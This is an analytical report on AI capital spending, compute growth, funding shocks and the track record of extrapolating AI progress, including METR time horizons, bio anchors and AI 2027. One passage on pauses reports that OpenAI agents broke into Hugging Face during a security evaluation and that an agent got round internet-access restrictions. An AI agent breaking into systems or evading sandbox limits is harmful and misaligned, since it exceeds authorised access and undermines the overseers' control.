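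All four forecasts show spending rising, but more slowly than before. Spending by TrendForce's nine companies is on course to grow 106% in 2026. If it grows by 25% to 60% in 2027 and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute, as Epoch AI estimates, companies will buy 1.9 to 2.4 times as much compute as in 2026. Gartner's forecast implies a yearly increase of only 1.7-fold. The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so these forecasts imply slower compute growth even without a crash. Rising prices make the slowdown larger. In April, Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in spending to higher component prices, according to 李 (2026), in *继谷歌财报引发抛售潮后，亚马逊、Meta与微软本周将面临投资者的审慎评估*.

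By early December none of the largest buyers had announced a clear spending cut. Microsoft came closest. It now plans to spend $170 billion in the fiscal year to June 2027, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). That is less than April's $190 billion, but the two figures may cover different years. Microsoft also spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the $50 billion it had forecast, because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. Oracle has said it will limit its outside financing, according to Mediafax's *„Cash is king” în cursa AI* (2026).

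The absence of cuts offers only limited reassurance, because the big companies confirmed their plans in October, before the worst of the selling. Alphabet won't give details for 2027 until it reports its fourth-quarter results. A few later signs point to continued spending. Dell, which makes AI servers, raised its revenue forecast in late November for the third time that year. Moody's published its trillion-dollar estimate on 30 November, according to Báo Mới's *Chi tiêu cho AI của các tập đoàn công nghệ lớn* (2026). A day later, Amazon sought to raise another $13 billion from investors.

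### Can revenue support the plans?

The six companies in Moody's forecast generated $644 billion in cash after dividends in the year to June, well short of the $800 billion they are spending in 2026. Moody's thinks most of them can take on more debt, but warns that higher borrowing costs could eventually slow the weaker ones. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an analyst's estimate that the big four will spend $600 billion more than they generate through 2028. That estimate assumes total spending of $1.8 trillion, which their plans for 2026 and 2027 alone would reach.

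Cloud computing sales rose 103% at Google, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 39% at Amazon in the third quarter, but this growth doesn't show how much banks, shops and hospitals are willing to pay for AI. AI companies are large cloud customers, and they pay partly with money from investors, including their own suppliers. For example, The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026) points out that Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which will fill its data centers with Nvidia chips.

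The AI companies' own sales are mixed. OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Anthropic's figure passed $65 billion over the summer and could exceed $100 billion by the end of 2026. One technology analyst, quoted in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*, thinks demand has probably shifted between companies rather than collapsed. OpenAI's revenue has been flat for only two months, and its new model is unpopular, so its results are weak evidence about the whole market.

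OpenAI has signed up for about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over 2027–2030, that is nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its present revenue. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it can pay for its next few training runs. But it can't keep growing as planned unless sales recover or investors put in much more money.

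Gartner's estimate for the industry is worse. Owners of AI data centers would need $8.5 trillion of revenue to cover the spending they have announced, their financing costs and a 12% return. Gartner expects AI revenue from those data centers to total at most $3.6 trillion over the period, and it expects trillions of dollars in write-downs to follow. Forecasts of AI revenue years ahead are not very reliable, but revenue would have to be more than twice Gartner's forecast for investors to earn that return.

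### How long before a model is worse for it?

A fall in share prices affects AI models only after several intermediate steps. The delays below are rough estimates, and the later ones assume ordinary construction and training times.

| Stage | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| From lower share prices to dearer credit | 2 to 8 weeks |
| From dearer credit to smaller orders | 1 to 6 months |
| From smaller orders to fewer chips entering service | 6 to 18 months |
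| From fewer chips to the end of a smaller training run | 3 to 6 months |
| From the end of training to release | 1 to 4 months |

Together the stages take one to three years. A funding shock in late 2026 would therefore affect new models between late 2027 and late 2029, most likely in 2028. The first stage can go quickly, as CoreWeave's bonds show. Orders change more slowly, because large companies tend to revise their budgets with their quarterly results and have already signed contracts. A developer who has paid for most of a building also has good reason to finish it.

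A crash in orders would slow compute growth without stopping it, because new chips add to the existing stock. If sales of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year, everything sold so far adds up to about 1.1 years of sales at the current rate. If sales then stopped growing, the stock would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.5-fold in the second. Even if sales fell by half overnight, the stock would grow by 46% in a year. These figures ignore chips that owners retire.

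A funding shortage could also slow progress sooner. An AI company that runs out of money can shrink its next training run at once, and the effect would show within perhaps six to nine months. The two leading developers are unlikely to run out in the coming year. Anthropic raised $81 billion from its stock market listing in November. Epoch AI estimates that the company now spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, so the money raised would cover two years at that rate.

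Once weaker models come out, it could take another year to tell a slower trend from an ordinary gap between releases. Strong benchmark scores in 2027 would therefore be little evidence that the market fall had not slowed progress.

### After the railway and fibre busts

Investors have lost fortunes on useful infrastructure before. Britain's railway mania collapsed in 1847, and overbuilt American railways helped to cause financial panics later in the century. In the late 1990s telecoms companies put about $500 billion into their networks. By 2001 only a few percent of the fibre-optic cable laid in America was in use, and WorldCom, Global Crossing and dozens of other companies went bankrupt. The cable eventually filled with internet traffic, and people who had bought bankrupt networks for a fraction of their cost did well.

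An AI bust would also leave behind capacity that surviving developers could buy or rent cheaply, but chips lose their value much faster than cable does. The Business Times puts a chip's useful life at two to five years. If new chips offer 1.49 times as much compute per dollar each year, a used chip at half its original price is a better deal than a new one only until it is 21 months old, and one at a fifth of its original price until it is about four years old. Older chips also use more electricity per calculation, which shortens both periods. In the third quarter, about 75% of Microsoft's capital spending went on short-lived equipment such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier, so most of what it is buying won't outlast a long slump.

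AI does not yet have idle chips comparable to the unused fibre. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, says the company has ten times as much qualified demand as available capacity through the end of 2027. He has an interest in saying so, and a customer who asks five suppliers for the same chips may be counted by all five. But while there is a queue, another customer can usually take the capacity that one cancels, so a downturn would have to use up the queue before chips stood idle.

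A bust might do AI research little harm for a year or two, or even help it, because compute would get cheaper. The damage would come later, when the old chips had fallen behind and few companies had ordered new ones.

### Power, memory and the supply of chips

Supply seems to limit construction more than money does. According to Moody's, customers have already reserved almost all the AI memory chips that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028. Connecting a data center to the grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs. Some US regulators refuse connections to projects that can't supply their own power, so developers are building their own generators. Some extra spending therefore raises prices instead of adding computing power.

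Training compute has been growing fivefold a year while the supply of new chips grows 2.5-fold, so the share of each year's new chips that a leading training run needs doubles every year. Nobody publishes that share, but it would reach 64% in five years if it is 2% today, or 80% in four years if it is 5%. Companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments, so training compute probably can't keep growing at its present rate beyond about 2030. In the OpenAI projections that Whitfill and colleagues used, the company's compute growth slows from about 2028.

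The size of the economy also limits spending. US investment in software and information-processing equipment reached 5.35% of the country's output in September 2026, compared with 4.46% at the height of the dot-com boom. If the big four's $750 billion in spending doubled every year, it would reach $12 trillion in 2030, more than a third of current annual US output. Spending growth has to slow well before then, even if investors remain confident.

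### Pauses and local bans

Companies can also slow down on purpose. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got round restrictions on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October.

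Pauses this short hardly affect a long-range forecast. If the time horizon doubles every four months, two weeks without any progress leaves it 8% shorter than it would have been, which is far less than METR's measurement error. The real loss is smaller because researchers can work on other things and chips keep arriving during a pause. By the end of November, OpenAI was selling a newer model, GPT-6.2.

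A lasting reduction in pace would matter much more. A field moving at half its usual rate loses a year of progress every two years. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for something like this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. But the presence of evaluators doesn't itself slow development, and coordination is harder because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has implied that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary. METR's data from Anthropic, which run through October, show faster progress and no sign of restraint.

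Local opposition may slow compute more than any of this. Over 1,000 American communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure in 2026, and local opponents blocked or delayed projects worth roughly $200 billion in the first half of the year. That is over a quarter of the big four's annual spending, but the share overstates the effect because building costs are spread over several years and many of these projects will go ahead later or elsewhere. New restrictions also take time to have an effect. Intrator says the midterm results won't affect CoreWeave because the data centers it needs for existing contracts already have permits or are under construction. If other companies are in the same position, new local bans will mainly reduce the capacity that opens in 2028 and after.

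### Now or much later

Some forecasters conclude from these limits that AI will either reach a given milestone within several years or take much longer. They argue that capability depends on effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), which is growing unusually fast. While that lasts, AI has a good chance of reaching the milestone in any given year. Once spending stops growing, effective compute will grow more slowly, and that chance will fall.

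Suppose a forecaster thinks the milestone needs between one and a trillion times today's effective compute, with each of the 12 factors of ten in that range equally likely. The table compares present growth with growth if AI spending rises only as fast as the world economy, at 3.5% a year, and chips keep improving at their present rate.

| Situation | Compute growth per year | Algorithmic growth per year | Chance of the milestone per year |
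|---|---|---|---|
| Present growth | 5× | 3× | 10% |
| Slow spending, algorithms unaffected | 1.5× | 3× | 6% |
| Slow spending, algorithms slow in proportion | 1.5× | 1.3× | 3% |

Four more years at the present rate would give a 39% chance of reaching the milestone. After that, the chance each year would be about a quarter to a half of the yearly chance during those four years. The trillionfold range is arbitrary, but the ratio between the rows doesn't depend on it. The argument is weaker for milestones that depend more on a new idea than on compute. It also makes the change look too sudden, since the forecasts for 2027 suggest spending growth will fade over several years.

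People usually reply that better algorithms could make up for the missing compute. In the slow-spending case, algorithms would have to improve almost tenfold a year instead of threefold to keep effective compute growing 15-fold a year. That is about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. Cotra calculates that Anthropic's algorithms have recently been improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before, so the required speed-up isn't far-fetched.

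But Anthropic achieved it while rapidly increasing its spending on compute, and if Tadepalli is right, much of the gain would end when the supply of chips stopped growing. AI research by AI could make up for that in the long run only if it became self-sustaining. That is more likely to happen while compute is still growing fast, which is another reason to expect major milestones either fairly soon or much later.

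## How have earlier extrapolations turned out?

Some AI forecasts are now old enough to check. The well-known ones tend to be striking successes or failures, so they can't show how often extrapolation works. A study that applied one rule to many technologies and counted every error is a better place to start.

### Fifty-three technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for products ranging from transistors and solar panels to beer. They extended the average rate of change over the five years before a past date and compared the result with what happened. Repeating this for every possible date gave them 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

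They treat each trend as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

y next year = y this year + μ + a random shock

where μ is the drift, the average yearly change. When a forecaster fits an ordinary straight line, a lucky year is a blip and costs should return to the line. In a random walk the luck is permanent, so the forecast has to start from the latest value.

The error then comes from two places. New shocks pile up, and the estimate of μ is slightly wrong, which matters more with every year. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m years of past changes, the average squared error is proportional to

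τ + τ²/m

The table takes the square root and gives the typical error as a multiple of one year's typical shock.

| Years ahead | Using 5 years of past changes | Using 16 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 6.7 |

These errors are in the logarithm of the cost, so they compound. If a typical shock changes the cost by a factor of 1.1, an error equal to ten such shocks in the same direction puts the forecast off by a factor of 2.6.

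The actual errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match these larger errors by assuming that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, they found no significant tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress. Further out, progress tended to be slower than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this. Some trends had structural breaks, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

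The test slightly favors extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen. They judged this from the whole record, including later data that a forecaster in the past would not have had.

Wright's law ties progress to an input instead of the calendar, predicting cost from the total number of units produced so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when the calendar method misses badly, Wright's law usually misses in the same direction and by a similar amount. This isn't very surprising, since production often grows at a steady rate too.

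### Predictions without a trend

The best-known failed predictions about AI weren't extrapolations of this kind. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation.

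None of the earlier forecasters had a measured rate of progress to extend. They had a few impressive programs and believed the remaining problems were like the ones those programs had solved. Their record is a good reason to distrust confident experts, but it is little evidence for or against extrapolating from trend lines.

### A compute trend that broke at once

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) reported that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing roughly tenfold a year. OpenAI thought this could continue for several more years, but warned that past trends can't show how long the trend will last.

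The AI and Compute trend stopped almost immediately. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that training compute doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times in the three years to 2018. Staying on the trend would have required a model trained with 100 times the compute of GPT-3. Growth has since resumed more slowly, doubling every 5.2 months by Epoch AI's estimate. Extending the old trend to today would give a figure several thousand times too high.

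Part of the cause was an outlier at the end of the line, where outliers tilt it most. The last points were DeepMind's AlphaGo programs, which learned to play the board game Go, and one of them used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system. DeepMind was willing to spend far more on Go than anyone was spending on other problems.

The other cause was money, and researchers predicted this problem early. Within weeks of the trend's publication, Carey warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. Lohn and Musser later estimated when this would happen in *AI and Compute* (2022), published by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. On the original trend, a single leading model would cost more than the entire annual output of the United States by June 2026, or by May 2027 if compute per dollar doubled every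 two years. A forecaster could have ruled out a long continuation by converting the trend into dollars, without knowing anything about AI.

AI kept advancing between 2018 and 2021, when GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out. Someone who correctly forecast that compute growth would slow could still have underestimated AI progress as a result.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published the AI forecast that was most influential over the next few years. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a human-level AI, using biological comparisons such as the computing power of a human brain or the total computation involved in evolving one. She then estimated when developers would have that much effective compute, and her central date was in the 2050s.

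Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by Scott Alexander, goes through what went wrong. The strange part of the model, the biological comparisons, hardly mattered. The forecast failed on growth rates:

| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

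The 2.8× is the assumed total divided by the algorithmic part. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error. Alexander says the model required growth of about twelve factors of ten, which would take 22 years at 3.6× a year and under 12 years at 10.7×.

Cotra said that algorithmic progress was the part of her forecast she had researched least. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. She lowered this rate, partly because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad goal. Later work suggested that matching AlexNet was an easy target with few gains left, and that progress at the frontier was much faster.

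With the measured rates, a successor to Cotra's model gives 2030 instead of 2043. Alexander counts this as a partial success for the method, since one bad number caused most of the error. The corrected date matches what many people in the field now expect, but their expectations are also forecasts. Only the inputs have been checked against what happened so far, because 2030 hasn't arrived yet.

A commenter under the Astral Codex Ten post also questions whether the rates set the date. The commenter suspects that a much earlier date would have looked absurd in 2020, and that Cotra would have adjusted other parts of the model to avoid it. Alexander replies that Cotra had only one usable study of algorithmic progress, so she had little freedom. The commenter points out that when Cotra later shortened her timelines, she made about five changes, and none of them was simply a higher rate of algorithmic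 progress. I don't think anyone can settle what would have happened, but the exchange shows how much a model that looks like arithmetic can depend on judgement.

### METR's seven-month doubling time

METR's original paper erred in the opposite direction from OpenAI's compute trend, by projecting growth that was too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. Doubling every seven months from there would have brought the horizon to 3.3 hours a year later and 6.6 hours by September 2026. The horizons reported for those dates are 12 and 40 hours, so the projection was about six times too low after 19 months, though changes to the task suite may explain some of the gap.

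The seven-month rate was an average over the years before the 2024 break. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the original report mentioned that the pace might have risen to one doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this. Extrapolating at those rates would have predicted a time horizon of 14 to 81 hours by September 2026, a range that includes the reported result.

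Recent points were therefore a better guide than the full record for horizons, but a worse one for compute. In both cases the last few points were steeper than the rest. The steeper compute points came from one company's unusual project. Models from several companies later followed the faster horizon trend, but in March 2025 a careful forecaster had little way of knowing that they would. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years they tested, which would have favoured METR's choice.

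METR's miss seems ordinary by the standard of other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also less predictable. In their data, the typical random shock in a year is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. For something that doubles every seven months, a 19-month forecast from six years of data should typically miss by a factor of 3.7. METR's miss was a factor of six, which is about 1.4 times as large on a logarithmic scale. This comparison stretches the formula, which comes from costs that mostly changed far more slowly.

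### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The scenario's timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of its writers.

The AI Futures Project assessed its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and concluded that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

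| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged and graded. It is an average over categories, and averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast is used, because the team's original graph contained an error. Measured 80% time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory the model should have produced.

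The scenario's prediction of how much AI would speed up research scored badly, mostly because its starting estimate was too high. After the scenario came out, METR published a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The team then lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025, and its estimate for the end of the year was about the same as the scenario's starting figure.

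Later in 2026, there were signs that progress had moved ahead of the scenario. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had already doubled, which Mowshowitz reads as several months ahead of the scenario, although how much of the doubling is due to AI is disputed. Anthropic's revenue also passed the $55 billion that the scenario projects for its leading company in 2026.

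Time horizons are well behind the scenario. At the scenario's speed, the 80% horizon would reach about three work weeks by the end of 2026. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is only 7 to 10 hours. Naam argues that the scenario overshoots even further on real research tasks. A forecast can be early on one measure and late on another, so a single grade for "pace" is weak evidence of when the milestone will come.

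### Panels and prediction sites

Forecasting panels have also erred in both directions. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical AI expert expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2030, and the typical superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other questions, expected it in 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The panel's median forecasts were also too low on several standard benchmarks, and in 2026 the institute said that the median expert on its newer panel still seemed to be underestimating progress.

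People surveyed about AI progress in 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, to reach 88% by the end of the year, and it reached 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that overestimating benchmark scores shouldn't lead forecasters as a whole to change their views much. It adds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, so a year of results can count more against some forecasters' views than others'.

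Forecasts can change a lot without the event becoming any easier to check, as they have on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts. In 2020 its forecasters thought general AI was about 50 years away. By the end of 2024 their median forecast was around 2031, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. Between those last two forecasts, the expected wait barely changed, because the date moved later about as fast as time passed.

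### The end of the population hyperbola

A trend can also break because the feedback loop behind it stops working. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed in *Science* that world population over the previous two thousand years fitted a hyperbola that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. A LessWrong post later proposed the same kind of curve for METR's time horizons.

The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people came up with more inventions, the inventions increased the food supply, and the extra food supported more people. Then, as people became richer, they started having fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more people. Population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year and is now below 1%. When the predicted date passed, just over 8 billion people were alive.

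This case is useful because the forecast looked right for so long. For 1990 the curve gave 5.0 billion people and the real figure was 5.3 billion, even though the growth rate had been falling for two decades. For 2010 the curve gave 10.9 billion, but there were 7 billion. Anyone who checked only the total would have noticed the break about thirty years late. For AI, the equivalent of checking the growth rate would be to check whether better models still lead to faster research and whether revenue still pays for more chips, instead of waiting for the headline measure to slow.

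### Do errors lean early or late?

Earlier extrapolations have erred in both directions. Simon's and Minsky's predictions, OpenAI's compute trend and most of *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress, while Cotra's growth rates, METR's seven-month doubling time and the 2022 tournament's forecasts underestimated it. Extrapolations from measured trends overshot when they were drawn after an unusual burst of progress and undershot when they averaged in slower years.

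The size of the errors is more predictable. Cotra's assumed annual growth factor for effective compute was about three times too low, an error that compounds to a factor of nearly 700 over six years. The second term in Farmer and Lafond's formula describes this effect, in which an error in the growth rate eventually outweighs all other errors.

Over a year or two, simple extrapolations have done fairly well compared with expert forecasts. On Todd's revenue figures, assuming that the leading AI companies would grow as fast in 2025 as in 2024 gave a forecast that was too low by about a third, while the survey's forecast was too low by about half. The best ECI score stayed near its trend line in 2026, though Ord had expected a slight slowdown. Experts don't always do better on slow-moving technologies either. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of US nuclear power costs that for decades were too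 low by roughly a factor of three.

These are only a handful of comparisons, and in each one somebody had to choose which trend line to extend. METR's data supported both a doubling time of seven months and a rate nearly twice as fast, and only one of them predicted well. A fair test would fix the measure and the number of years in advance, then score the same rule on dozens of AI trends, including unremarkable ones.

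A fair assessment of earlier extrapolations would need to include forecasts that nobody remembers. Kokotajlo got the chance to write *AI 2027* partly because a scenario he wrote in 2021 had held up so well. *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten, says he got nearly all of it right, with a few misses, such as expecting AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, when it did so in 2022. (Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge.) But many people made predictions about AI in 2021, and one of them was always likely to look prophetic. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts by many people, includes two that didn't come true: Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems that year.

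## How can a forecast allow for a rate that changes?

Most of those misses came from the growth rate. To see what a change in the rate does to a forecast date, suppose a time horizon now doubles every four months. It could keep that pace, slow to one doubling every eight months after the first year, or speed up so that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Doublings needed | Constant | Slows after a year | Speeds up |
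|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| 6 | 24 months | 36 months | 19 months |
| 20 | 80 months | 148 months | 35 months |

GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon is 40 hours. Three doublings would raise it to about two work-months, six to a little over a work-year, and 20 to about 21,000 work-years. The choice of case makes little difference to how long three doublings take. For six doublings, the slowest case takes about twice as long as the fastest. For 20, it takes four times as long, which adds more than nine years.

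The simplest precaution is to extrapolate only a short way ahead. A line that has been straight for many years often stays straight for another year or two, according to *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI's present trend began only in 2024, so even two years may be too far.

### Forecasting further ahead

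A forecaster who needs a distant date can weight each growth curve by how likely it seems. For the milestone 20 doublings away, suppose the constant case gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The chance of reaching it is then 25% within four years and 75% within seven. Combining probabilities this way is better than averaging the dates, because the weighted average here is 86 months, which none of the curves predicts, and it would be infinite if any curve levelled off below the milestone. The weights are mostly judgement, since very different curves fit about equally well in the Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data.

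Another method lets the rate change at random. Suppose the four-month doubling time has a 30% chance of changing at the end of each year, which is about what Lindy's Law implies for a two-year-old trend. For simplicity, it can change only once and is equally likely to halve or double.

| Doublings needed | Chance that the rate never changes on the way | Median wait | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
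| 6 | 70% | 24 months | 18 to 36 months |
| 20 | 12% | 80 months | 46 to 148 months |

The medians are the same as for a steady trend, so a forecaster who publishes only a median hides most of the effect of a changing rate. Farmer and Lafond's random shocks also make errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead, but here the rate itself can change permanently.

Forecasters can also model the inputs to AI progress, as Whitfill and colleagues did with compute. This helps when forecasters have some warning of a change, such as a company's spending plans, but it requires them to estimate how each input affects ability.

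Finally, a forecast can be conditional. For example, the AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. On that condition, the project's Brendan Halstead gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to fully automate a leading company's coding by January 2030. Someone who thinks the condition has a 70% chance of holding, and who gives the milestone a 30% chance by that date if the condition fails, should put the overall chance at 51%.

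### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combines most of these methods to forecast the arrival of an "automated coder". This is defined as an AI system such that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using the system for coding.

The model starts by extending METR's trend to the horizon that an automated coder would need. It then allows the trend to bend for three reasons:

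- Growth in compute and staff may slow, which bends the trend down.
- AI may speed up AI research, which bends it up.
- Each doubling of the horizon may need less effective compute than the last, which also bends it up.

Many of the values in the model are guesses. The forecasters give a range for each one and run the model many times with values drawn from those ranges.

The third reason is why the model has a superexponential term. The argument is that some future AI will outperform people on tasks of every length, so that AI's time horizon should be infinite. But in a January 2026 list of the time horizon's limits, METR warned that a small change in this term can move the model's date for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to set the term.

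The forecasters adjust the model's results by judgement, and their medians have moved a lot:

| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the change. Both forecasters had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo cut to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

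We can estimate how much Kokotajlo's date depends on the trend bending upward by holding the doubling time constant. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour in February 2026. Reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours would take 11 more doublings. At four months each, that is 44 months, or October 2029. Kokotajlo's median was more than a year earlier.

The August 2026 update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. According to a reader's comment under the AI Futures Project post, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all mental work is November 2028. Halstead put the chance of the automated coder arriving at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His version of the model produced 70% and nearly 90%, but he thought that was too confident.

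Lifland also allows for flaws in the model. The earlier model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, but he chose 2030 to account for unknown errors, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. In December 2025, his 80% interval for the automated coder ran from 2027 to 2085.

### A curve that always reaches infinity

In mid-2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of that earlier model. It had given about 40% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the horizon after t months is

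horizon = H₀ × (1 − αt/d)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, after d/α months. With the model's central values of 4.5 months for d and 10% for α, that takes 45 months. The starting horizon H₀ doesn't affect this date, so even an AI that could do only a nanosecond of human work would reach an infinite horizon on the same day. The forecasters had also set α at exactly 10%, with no allowance for error.

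The critic also objected to the "exponential" version of the model because it added a speed-up from AI research. Run backwards, the model implied that AI progress was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30% in 2022–2024. The critic then fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's few data points, and they matched almost equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months. The critic thought METR was right to fit nothing more complicated than an exponential.

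Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several mistakes and paid the critic a $500 bounty. They agreed, for instance, that a graph they had shared did not represent their model's typical results. But they defended using judgement for factors that lacked data, because they thought those factors were too important to leave out. They also asked which better model people should use. The critic declined to offer one and recommended plans that would still work if forecasts turned out badly wrong.

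I think the critic was right about how fragile the model was. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt it in December 2025, the forecast date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, more because of changes to the model than because of new evidence about AI. But extrapolating a plain exponential also involves guesswork, because it means assuming that all the omitted effects cancel out.

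The next year's data couldn't settle whether the doubling time was steady or shrinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025. For fourteen months later, a steady 4.5-month doubling time predicted 2.2 hours, and the curve with shrinking doubling times predicted 2.9 hours. METR's chart showed about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so both predictions were too low, and the gap between them was smaller than the measurement error.

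### Extrapolating uplift instead

By August 2026 the forecasters themselves saw "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. Nobody knew which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one is enough. So they added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1:

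wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2× at the time, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20×. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the forecast changes when one of these estimates changes.

| Change | Wait |
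|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months |
| 32× needed | 25 months |
| Uplift of 1.2× now | 33 months |
| Uplift of 4× now | 13 months |

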